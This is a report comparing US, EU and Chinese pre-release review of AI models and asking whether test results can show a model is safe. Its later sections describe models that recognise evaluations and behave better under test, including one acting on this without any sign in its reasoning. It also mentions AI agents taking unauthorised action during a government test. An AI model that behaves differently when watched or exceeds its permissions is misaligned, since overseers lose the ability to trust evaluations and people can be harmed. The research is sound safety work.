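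The episode gave hospitals and banks almost no help in deciding whether to use GPT-5.6. They could learn that CAISI had tested the model, but not which tests it ran, how the model scored, or what score would have kept it off the market. The White House would not confirm that the model had been cleared, so no official had to defend the decision.

### A framework that only participants can read

OpenAI and its critics both expected the framework required by the June order to replace these improvised decisions with rules. On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete, but gave no immediate details of the measures the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

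The next day White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Sources told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Trump's order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but it neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework.

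Some of the contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the meeting, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open models. Officials can test those without permission once they are released, so there is some logic in reserving early access for closed ones. But a model's danger doesn't depend on whether its maker publishes it, and a business choosing between an open and a closed model cannot use the government's review to compare them.

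Smaller developers complained that they did not know the rules. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry knew no more than the public about which models the framework covered, where the thresholds were, and who the trusted partners were. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, because they can plan a launch around a threshold that a newcomer may discover only when an official calls. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

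Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), lists the information it sought as the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

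The White House's refusal, dated 30 October, covered all 30 records, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) examines the government's index of them. One record is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, the only record the government identified as dealing with its legal authority. The other 28 are emails and a letter telling AI companies which partners officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest of these is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview, so officials appear to have been clearing customers in writing five weeks before the framework existed. The documents that Bot Mutiny reviewed in early November showed no court ruling on the refusal.

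The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and it relied on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information. It withheld the emails partly because companies had supplied their customer lists in confidence, and it withheld the draft order because it contained legal advice and internal deliberation.

These reasons are stronger for some documents than for others. A hostile state would like to know which hospitals and power companies have early access to a powerful hacking tool, and developers could game a test whose questions they had seen. Neither concern is a reason to keep the definition of a covered model secret. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker, but sees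 no justification for hiding definitions and criteria.

He also argues that secrecy defeats the purpose of testing. The public wants a second opinion on a company's safety claims, and it cannot use an opinion whose author, method and conclusion are all hidden. People will suspect favouritism if officials clear a model and a grudge if they block it. Londoño is hostile to AI regulation in general, but this argument doesn't depend on that hostility. It is weaker if the government only wants to give defenders time to fix their systems before attackers get the same model, because that could work in secret. But it would not show that the model was safe to buy, and an official who says "approve" invites people to think it does.

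### The same agency sets the standard and applies it

Publishing the framework would not solve another problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both helps set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models cross it. Trump's order has other agencies help develop the benchmark and requires the director to consult them, but nobody outside the government checks the result, so the people best placed to notice if the benchmark measures the wrong skills are those who built it.

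The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. They have secure buildings, suitable staff and no financial stake in any developer's model. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use. The federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and money. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a water company or a small bank could tell whether it qualified.

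This would probably catch technical mistakes. It would be less effective against pressure from senior officials, since the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The benchmark is also classified, so the public would be assured that someone else had checked it but couldn't read the findings.

### Is it licensing?

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, recalled arguing when Trump signed the order that its voluntary programme was really involuntary licensing. He was writing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's preview, and thought the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. His main complaint was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration.

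Adam Conner reached a similar conclusion from the other side of politics in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But he argues that once the government had forced one company's model off the market, every other developer had to treat a request as a threat. He worries that a president could use that power in secret, for example to give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. He wants Congress to require disclosure and give companies recourse to the courts. In *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) also asked whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which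 had become a practical question after September's request to keep new models from AISI.

The administration's answer rests on section 3(c) and on the official's statement that companies decide for themselves when to release. OpenAI partly supported this answer by calling its own cooperation voluntary. Axios's source also said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. Fable 5 was also not a clear case of punishment for refusing a test, because Anthropic had let the government test the model before launch and still lost access to its market.

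For 18 days the controls on Fable 5 came close to a licensing requirement in the strict sense. They formally restricted only foreigners' access, but Anthropic legally needed permission to serve those users and had no practical way to serve anyone else. GPT-5.6 is different, because officials have not identified any law that OpenAI would have broken by ignoring them. If Axios's source is right, GPT-5.6 received a clearance. Whether that clearance worked like a licence depends on what the government would have done to a company that launched without one, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tested that.

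## Approval in law: European conformity assessment and Chinese filing

In July 2026 American officials cleared GPT-5.6 without publishing the criteria it had to meet. The European Union and China set out their approval procedures in published law, so a company can read in advance what it must show and to whom. The EU's procedure covers AI products for sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, but not the general-purpose models inside them. China's covers chatbots and other generative services for the public, and much of what its officials check is political content.

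### How a high-risk product gets its CE mark

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, follows the method Europe already uses for toys and lifts. Before selling a product, a company must complete a conformity assessment to show that the product meets its legal requirements. The Act requires this only for "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that other EU laws already regulate, such as the AI in robot-assisted surgery. The rest serve purposes listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples.

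The company that puts a system on the market, which the Act calls the provider, may decide for itself that a system in one of the Annex III areas poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It must then document its reasoning before the sale and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning. Software that profiles people can't be exempted this way, so most CV-ranking tools will remain high-risk.

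Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for a high-risk system. The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, examine the training data for bias and write technical documentation. The system must keep logs, come with usable instructions, allow a person to oversee it, and be accurate, robust and secure. Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Almost none of these requirements are numerical. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions, but it sets no limit on how many good applicants a CV-sorter may wrongly reject.

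The provider usually checks the system against these requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online edition of the provision, sets out who does the assessment according to the system's purpose. In seven of Annex III's eight areas, including employment and education, the provider assesses its own system through "internal control". In the eighth, biometrics, which includes facial recognition, a provider that has fully applied the official technical standards may choose between internal control and a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. Any other provider must use a notified body. Providers can choose any notified body, except that a public authority takes that role for systems meant for the police, immigration or asylum services.

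*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out three steps for internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the product match that documentation. Nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the product goes on sale.

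Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the same two subjects, the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for the training and test data, require further tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which under Article 44 lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in a regulated product. It can renew the certificate after a reassessment, or suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the certificate hasn't expired. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

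On both routes, the provider finally signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the product, and adds the CE mark. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark. A buyer who sees no number can conclude that the provider assessed its own product, though few buyers are likely to know this.

| Kind of AI | Who assesses it before sale | When the main duties apply |
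|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The provider or a notified body, depending on the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Nobody certifies them | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

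Most CE marks on AI systems will rest on a maker's declaration rather than a certificate, as international standards organisations use those terms. Even for products that other laws regulate, legislators did not want AI alone to trigger an outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, confirms that a manufacturer may still assess itself where the product's own law allows this, provided it has applied standards that also cover the AI requirements.

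Self-assessment is cheaper, spares small companies the wait for one of the few qualified assessors, and leaves the work to the provider, who knows the product best. A provider that signs a false declaration also risks a fine, since authorities can demand the file later. But they would probably look only after something had gone wrong, and a rejected job applicant seldom knows enough to complain. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas if internal control proves ineffective and enough assessors are available. It has not used that power so far.

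### Later deadlines and one finished standard

Nobody has to complete any of these assessments yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to the dates in the table. Legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Providers and users of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Employers will therefore be able to buy both marked and unmarked hiring tools legally for some years.

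Article 40 gives the standards legal force. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it then reviews each standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if the standard accurately reflects the law. A system that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat it as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission went a little further and described manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant".

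Whoever writes the standards therefore largely decides what "appropriate" accuracy means. Much of that drafting happens in committees that outsiders find hard to follow. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this with the Commission in late November, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The committees are well behind schedule. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that they missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the Commission's first citation of one of their standards, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026. The other standards were still in development that month.

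EN 18286 is a quality management standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for any organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector. It governs how a company works but sets no level of performance for the company's AI systems, so a company can follow it faithfully and still produce a hiring tool that ranks people badly.

If the missing standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, don't arrive by December 2027, Article 43 will require every provider of a new biometric system to have it assessed by a notified body. Providers of hiring tools will assess their own systems either way, but without them they will have less guidance.

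### General-purpose models get no certificate

Conformity assessment applies to systems with a particular use. The Act has no procedure for certifying a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra, but it places duties on the model's provider. Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking their safeguards, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

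A provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it complies. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but European Parliament Research points out that only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

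The Digital Omnibus also made the code slightly less official. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding legal act, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now publishes its view of whether a code is adequate, but that view does not cover any company's model.

A signature on the code shows that a company has publicly promised to work in a certain way. Under the safety chapter, the company writes a framework for managing systemic risk, tests its model and reports to the EU AI Office. It also decides for itself, within the code's guidelines, how much risk is acceptable. Much of the chapter is about internal organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one of the chapter's commitments, which requires a provider to say who oversees systemic risk, who owns it,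 who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance about it. The provider must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

Such arrangements probably make it harder for a company to ignore bad results, but a well-organised company can still misjudge its model. Signing the code also doesn't show that a company keeps its promises or that the AI Office agrees with its reports. Meta's refusal to sign doesn't put it in breach, since it may demonstrate compliance by other means. The main practical difference is that, when supervising companies, the office can hold a signatory to the code, whereas Meta has to explain why its own method is good enough.

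Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's rules on AI models, which led Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) to call Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information from the provider. If these are insufficient, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give the evaluators access to the model, which can include its source code. Article 93 then lets the office require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk that the evaluation has shown to be serious, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

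The AI Office can therefore take a model off the European market, but when the Office says nothing about a model, buyers cannot tell whether it found no problems or never examined the model.

The office comes closer to certifying some finished systems. The amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union make it responsible for any outside assessment that the Act requires of a system whose provider also developed the underlying model, or of one built into a very large online platform. Because the first group excludes AI in regulated products, in practice this should mean mostly biometric systems. Notified bodies will do the assessments on the Commission's behalf, and the provider will pay them directly. Their certificates will cover the biometric system but not the model inside it.

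### A CV-screening product built on Tarn-4

Suppose in spring 2028 a Dutch supermarket chain wants to buy PellRank, an invented product that reads CVs and ranks applicants. Its provider, a small company called Pell, built it on Tarn-4, the invented model from earlier. PellRank carries a CE mark with no number after it.

The chain may infer that Pell has taken legal responsibility for PellRank, claims that it meets the Act's requirements, and should have a technical file supporting that claim. If Pell has followed EN 18286, the chain has some reason to think Pell has orderly procedures for testing and for handling complaints. The chain can look up PellRank's stated accuracy in the instructions and ask which applicants Pell used to measure it.

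The CE mark doesn't show that anyone outside Pell has tested PellRank. Article 43 gives hiring tools no route to certification by a notified body, so Pell couldn't have obtained a certificate even if it had wanted to pay for one. The mark also doesn't show that PellRank ranks men and women equally well for jobs at a Dutch supermarket. Pell might have tested it on applications for office work in Germany, so its declaration could be honest even if the product is unsuitable for the supermarket.

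The mark covers Tarn-4 only as a component of PellRank. Pell has to consider whether the model's behaviour makes the rankings inaccurate or biased, but it has no reason to find out whether Tarn-4 helps people attack computer networks. Employers therefore can't take the mark as a sign that the model itself is safe. Even on bias, Pell will depend heavily on what Tarn discloses. The amended Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that Pell needs to comply, and both risk fines if they don't.

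If Tarn has signed the code of practice, the chain learns only that Tarn has promised to manage systemic risks, which are different from unfair rankings. If a later update to Tarn-4 changes how PellRank scores applicants, Pell may need a new conformity assessment, but Pell itself initially decides whether the modification is substantial and then carries out the new assessment.

The Act also requires the chain to follow the system's instructions, have competent staff oversee the rankings and tell applicants that it is using the system. If the chain turned a general-purpose chatbot into a CV-screener instead of using PellRank, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and have to do the conformity assessment itself.

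### China's filing system

China checks more before launch than the EU does, and it sets numerical criteria for the test. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service for the mainland public could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description that fits almost any chatbot.

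The provider first tests its service or hires someone to do so. It submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with supporting material such as its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and the rules it gave the people who labelled its training data. The provincial office reviews the file, tries out the service and passes the application to the national regulator. If the national regulator is also satisfied, it gives the service a filing number and adds it to a published list, and the provider must display the number to users. The list had 302 services at the end of 2024 and has grown a good deal since. A company that builds an app on a model already on the list usually needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office.

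China's filing process works much like a licence in practice, although the regulator doesn't call it one. A provider breaks the rules if it opens a covered service to the public without completing the process, and officials can hold an application back until they are satisfied.

The test itself comes from a national standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which has been in force since 1 November 2025 and replaced a technical document from early 2024. It is formally a recommended standard, but officials use it to judge applications. It lists 31 risks in five groups and sets these pass marks for what a service produces:

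| Test | Smallest permitted sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent of answers acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 | No more than 5 per cent refused |

At the minimum sample sizes, a service could give 100 unacceptable answers in the first test, respond to 15 forbidden questions in the second, and still pass. It is also unclear whether any such percentage measures safety. The provider compiles the question banks, so it partly chooses what its service is tested on, although officials can ask the service other questions when they review it.

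The standard also covers training data. A provider must check samples from each source and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. Human reviewers must examine at least 4,000 items from the assembled data, and at least 96 per cent of those items must pass.

Much of this is content control. The first group of risks covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the country's image. The second covers discrimination. The question bank must include at least 50 questions on each risk in these two groups, but only 20 on each risk in the other three, which cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in specialised uses such as medical advice. The limit on refusals discourages providers from making their chatbots avoid politics altogether, because the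 questions a chatbot should answer include harmless ones about China's political system, history and culture.

A Chinese user can therefore infer from a filing number that officials outside the company have reviewed the service, which a Dutch employer can't infer from Pell's CE mark. The number is decent evidence that a chatbot usually avoids forbidden political content, but much weaker evidence that it would refuse to help a determined hacker. DeepSeek offers its chatbot to the Chinese public under this system, yet its models did badly in CAISI's jailbreak tests. These results are compatible because the filing covers a service with its keyword filters in place, while anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

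China's rules also exempt companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese supermarket that ranked job applicants with an in-house tool would not have to file it, so a product that carries a CE mark in Europe could fall entirely outside China's system.

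## Whether test results can support a verdict of safety

Chinese officials compare a chatbot's results with published pass marks, and a European notified body can demand further tests before it issues a certificate. Both procedures assume that someone can get from test results to a judgement about the product. In 2024 AISI thought the science was too young for anyone to do this with the safety of a frontier model. Some critics go further and doubt that tests of a model's behaviour could ever be enough. Pieced together from several authors, their argument has four premises:

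1. A certificate of safety asserts an upper limit on the harm a model will do.
2. A test brings out only some of a model's abilities, so it sets a lower limit on what the model can do.
3. The model's safeguards, the tools connected to it and the ways people use it change after the test.
4. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

The critics conclude that passing a test does not establish that a model is safe.

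### What a clean result leaves open

A certificate that called a hypothetical model, Tarn-4, safe would have to mean that the harm it does stays below some level, since no product can meet a standard of never doing harm. But testers see only a sample of what a model does, and they have to infer from that sample whether the harm stays below that level.

Suppose they run 3,000 conversations that resemble ordinary use, and Tarn-4 gives no harmful answer in any of them. The observed failure rate is zero, but a model that fails once in every 2,000 conversations would produce the same clean record more than a fifth of the time. Statisticians therefore ask how high the true failure rate could be before a clean record became very unlikely. If the rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^3000. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives a p of about 0.1 per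 cent, which is the 95 per cent upper limit. (A good shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials.)

If people use the model a billion times a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means a million harmful answers a day. The true rate could be far lower, but the test hasn't ruled out 0.1 per cent. To rule out more than one harmful answer a day, the testers would need about three billion conversations without a failure.

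Even the 0.1 per cent limit holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers might produce their 3,000 conversations by rewording 100 basic requests. If Tarn-4 responds the same way to every version of a request, the testers have in effect run only 100 trials, and the limit rises to about 3 per cent. Attackers look for a wording that works and then reuse it, rather than picking requests at random, so an average failure rate is a poor guide to how well a model will resist them.

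Someone also has to decide whether a test result meets the standard. Suppose a standard allows a model to give harmful answers to no more than 2 per cent of one kind of request. Testers try 200 requests and get two harmful answers. One official sees a failure rate of 1 per cent and passes the model. Another considers which true failure rates could plausibly have produced that result, finds that the 95 per cent confidence interval reaches about 3.6 per cent, and fails it. (A one-sided limit, the kind calculated for the 3,000 conversations, would be about 3.1 per cent, also above the 2 per cent allowed.) Neither official has made a mistake, because the standard didn't specify whether its limit applied to the observed rate or the true one.

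Both ways of deciding can lead to mistakes. The first official would pass any model with up to four failures in 200, so a model that really fails 3 per cent of the time would pass in about 28 per cent of attempts. The second official could pass only a model with no failures, and so would reject a model that really fails 1 per cent of the time, well within the standard, in about 87 per cent of attempts. China's pass marks work like the first official's rule, since they apply to the percentage observed in the sample. More testing makes the choice matter less. With 20 failures in 2,000 requests, the upper limit is about 1.5 per cent and both officials would pass the model. With only 200 requests, they have to decide which mistake would be worse, and they can't do that with statistics.

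### Testers may miss what a model can do

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been set up badly by the testers. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which researchers found that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5 per cent of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

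Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They argue that no amount of current testing can establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell when tests have brought out everything the model can do.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much one part of the test set-up matters: the amount of computing a model may do while it works on a task. They counted this in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, set a far higher token limit than usual on most of the benchmarks, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in half of those attempts the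 researchers told it whether its answers were right.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
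| HealthBench, hard questions (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied considerably between models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained about 15 points when they learned whether each answer was right and about eight when they didn't. This difference matters for security tests because a real hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked.

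McFadyen and colleagues also reported results for ten models on 71 hacking challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving at that limit. Newer models did better at high limits and solved harder tasks, so a test with a low fixed limit could understate ability more with each generation.

The medical benchmark is a partial exception. All six models stopped improving within the usual limit, even though a much larger limit was available. This is some evidence that the models had reached their best performance, but only for this way of running the test. McFadyen and colleagues warn that other tools or other ways of using the computing power might still produce larger gains.

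Barnett and Thiergart concede that testers don't need to find everything a model can do to judge whether criminals could misuse it. They only need to be better than the criminals at finding its capabilities. Testers can have advantages that criminals lack, such as permission to train the model further or access to a version without safeguards. With those advantages, a government body might reasonably say that an amateur will get no serious help from Tarn-4. It would struggle to say the same about a hostile state with its own experts. Testers also lose their advantage if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it.

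The concession does not cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out. For this risk, Barnett and Thiergart see no substitute for the missing upper limit on the model's abilities, and they think testers would also need to know how the model tends to behave in situations nobody has tried.

### The model and its uses change

In its early lessons, AISI gave examples of changes that might call for a new test. A developer might connect the model to web search, train it for a particular field, let it handle longer documents or allow customers to train it themselves. AISI would also have reason to test again if outsiders published better software for running agents or a new way around the safeguards, even if the developer had changed nothing.

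Officials knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch, despite all the testing beforehand.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. They argued that most questions about safety make no sense until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and only the web page behind the link is malicious. Because the model that writes the email has no access to that page, a developer could prevent it from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all.

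Narayanan and Kapoor think testers are wasting their time when they ask whether anyone could misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They want testers to look instead for new things that attackers can do, so that others can prepare defences such as better email filters. Their claim is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also accept exceptions. For instance, they think a model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, whatever the user intends to do with it.

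Engineers in other fields already work much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car means particular road layouts and speed limits. People who work on frontier models mostly ask about dangers that don't depend on any one application, such as whether a model would explain how to make a bomb.

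A reply to the newsletter, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that developers should put some protections in the model and others in the surrounding product or workplace. This seems right, and changes in models since 2024 have strengthened the argument. In the examples from 2024, a person uses text from a chatbot to do harm. By 2026, AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people during one of AISI's tests. When the model itself carries out the attack, testers can learn more about the danger by studying the model, although they still need to know which tools and accounts it will have.

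### Products that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that detected an official test. From the 2009 model year, the company sold them in the United States with software that monitored steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In the laboratory test, a car drives on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected this pattern, it ran the emissions controls in full. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The Environmental Protection Agency kept certifying new models for years, and Americans bought about half a million of these cars.

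In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on real roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted to the device only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

The laboratory's measurements of Volkswagen's cars were accurate, but officials wrongly assumed that the cars would be as clean on the road. AI testers make a similar assumption. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise the test, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. An inspector may then have no suspicious code to find.

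In *EvalDetectBench* (September 2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They gave the models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it seemed to come from a real workflow or an assessment. They then calculated the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

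The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested always scored highest. All three companies have since released stronger models, which can probably recognise tests at least as well. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted during a task. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, treat their scores as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, provided the models answered honestly.

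Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tried a similar exercise on 37 mostly small open-weight models. Of these, 24 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for humans in earlier research. Several models seem to have been recognising the format. On a set that included real requests in benchmark style and test questions in casual language, the best score fell to 0.62 and some of the better models fell to chance.

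### Whether models act on what they recognise

The argument against certification depends on models changing their behaviour when they recognise a test, and the evidence for that is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models several versions of 200 harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18 per cent of the plain requests, 13 per cent when the prompt warned that a grader would assess the response, and 12 per cent when it said the situation was real. Perhaps any reminder of consequences makes these models more careful, whether or not they think they are being tested.

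Averages also hide large differences. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons between a plain and a reworded prompt were statistically significant, yet one small Qwen model complied 30 percentage points more often when the prompt called the situation hypothetical. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, also found that test awareness affected models differently. The kind of test a model thinks it is taking may matter too. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took them for a test of how well it followed instructions than when it took them for a test of its limits.

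Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then misbehaved more and said less often that it was being tested, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well partly because it suspected a test. Suppressing those patterns may also have affected the model in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the good behaviour depended on that suspicion.

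Other studies found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap in compliance above 1 per cent. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they had mentioned being tested. Nearly all of this research is in English, although people use the models in many other languages.

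Testers can't rely on a model's responses to show whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal activity that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models they examined. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal was barely related to whether the model mentioned being tested. The forum overview *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Mythos has acted on such awareness without any trace of it in its written reasoning.

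Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably does what its makers intend. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. An auditor in the same position would have to state that they could not reach a conclusion.

Testers have two main ways to reduce the problem, and the first is to intervene inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. Adjusting a model this way requires access to its inner workings, which companies don't routinely give outsiders.

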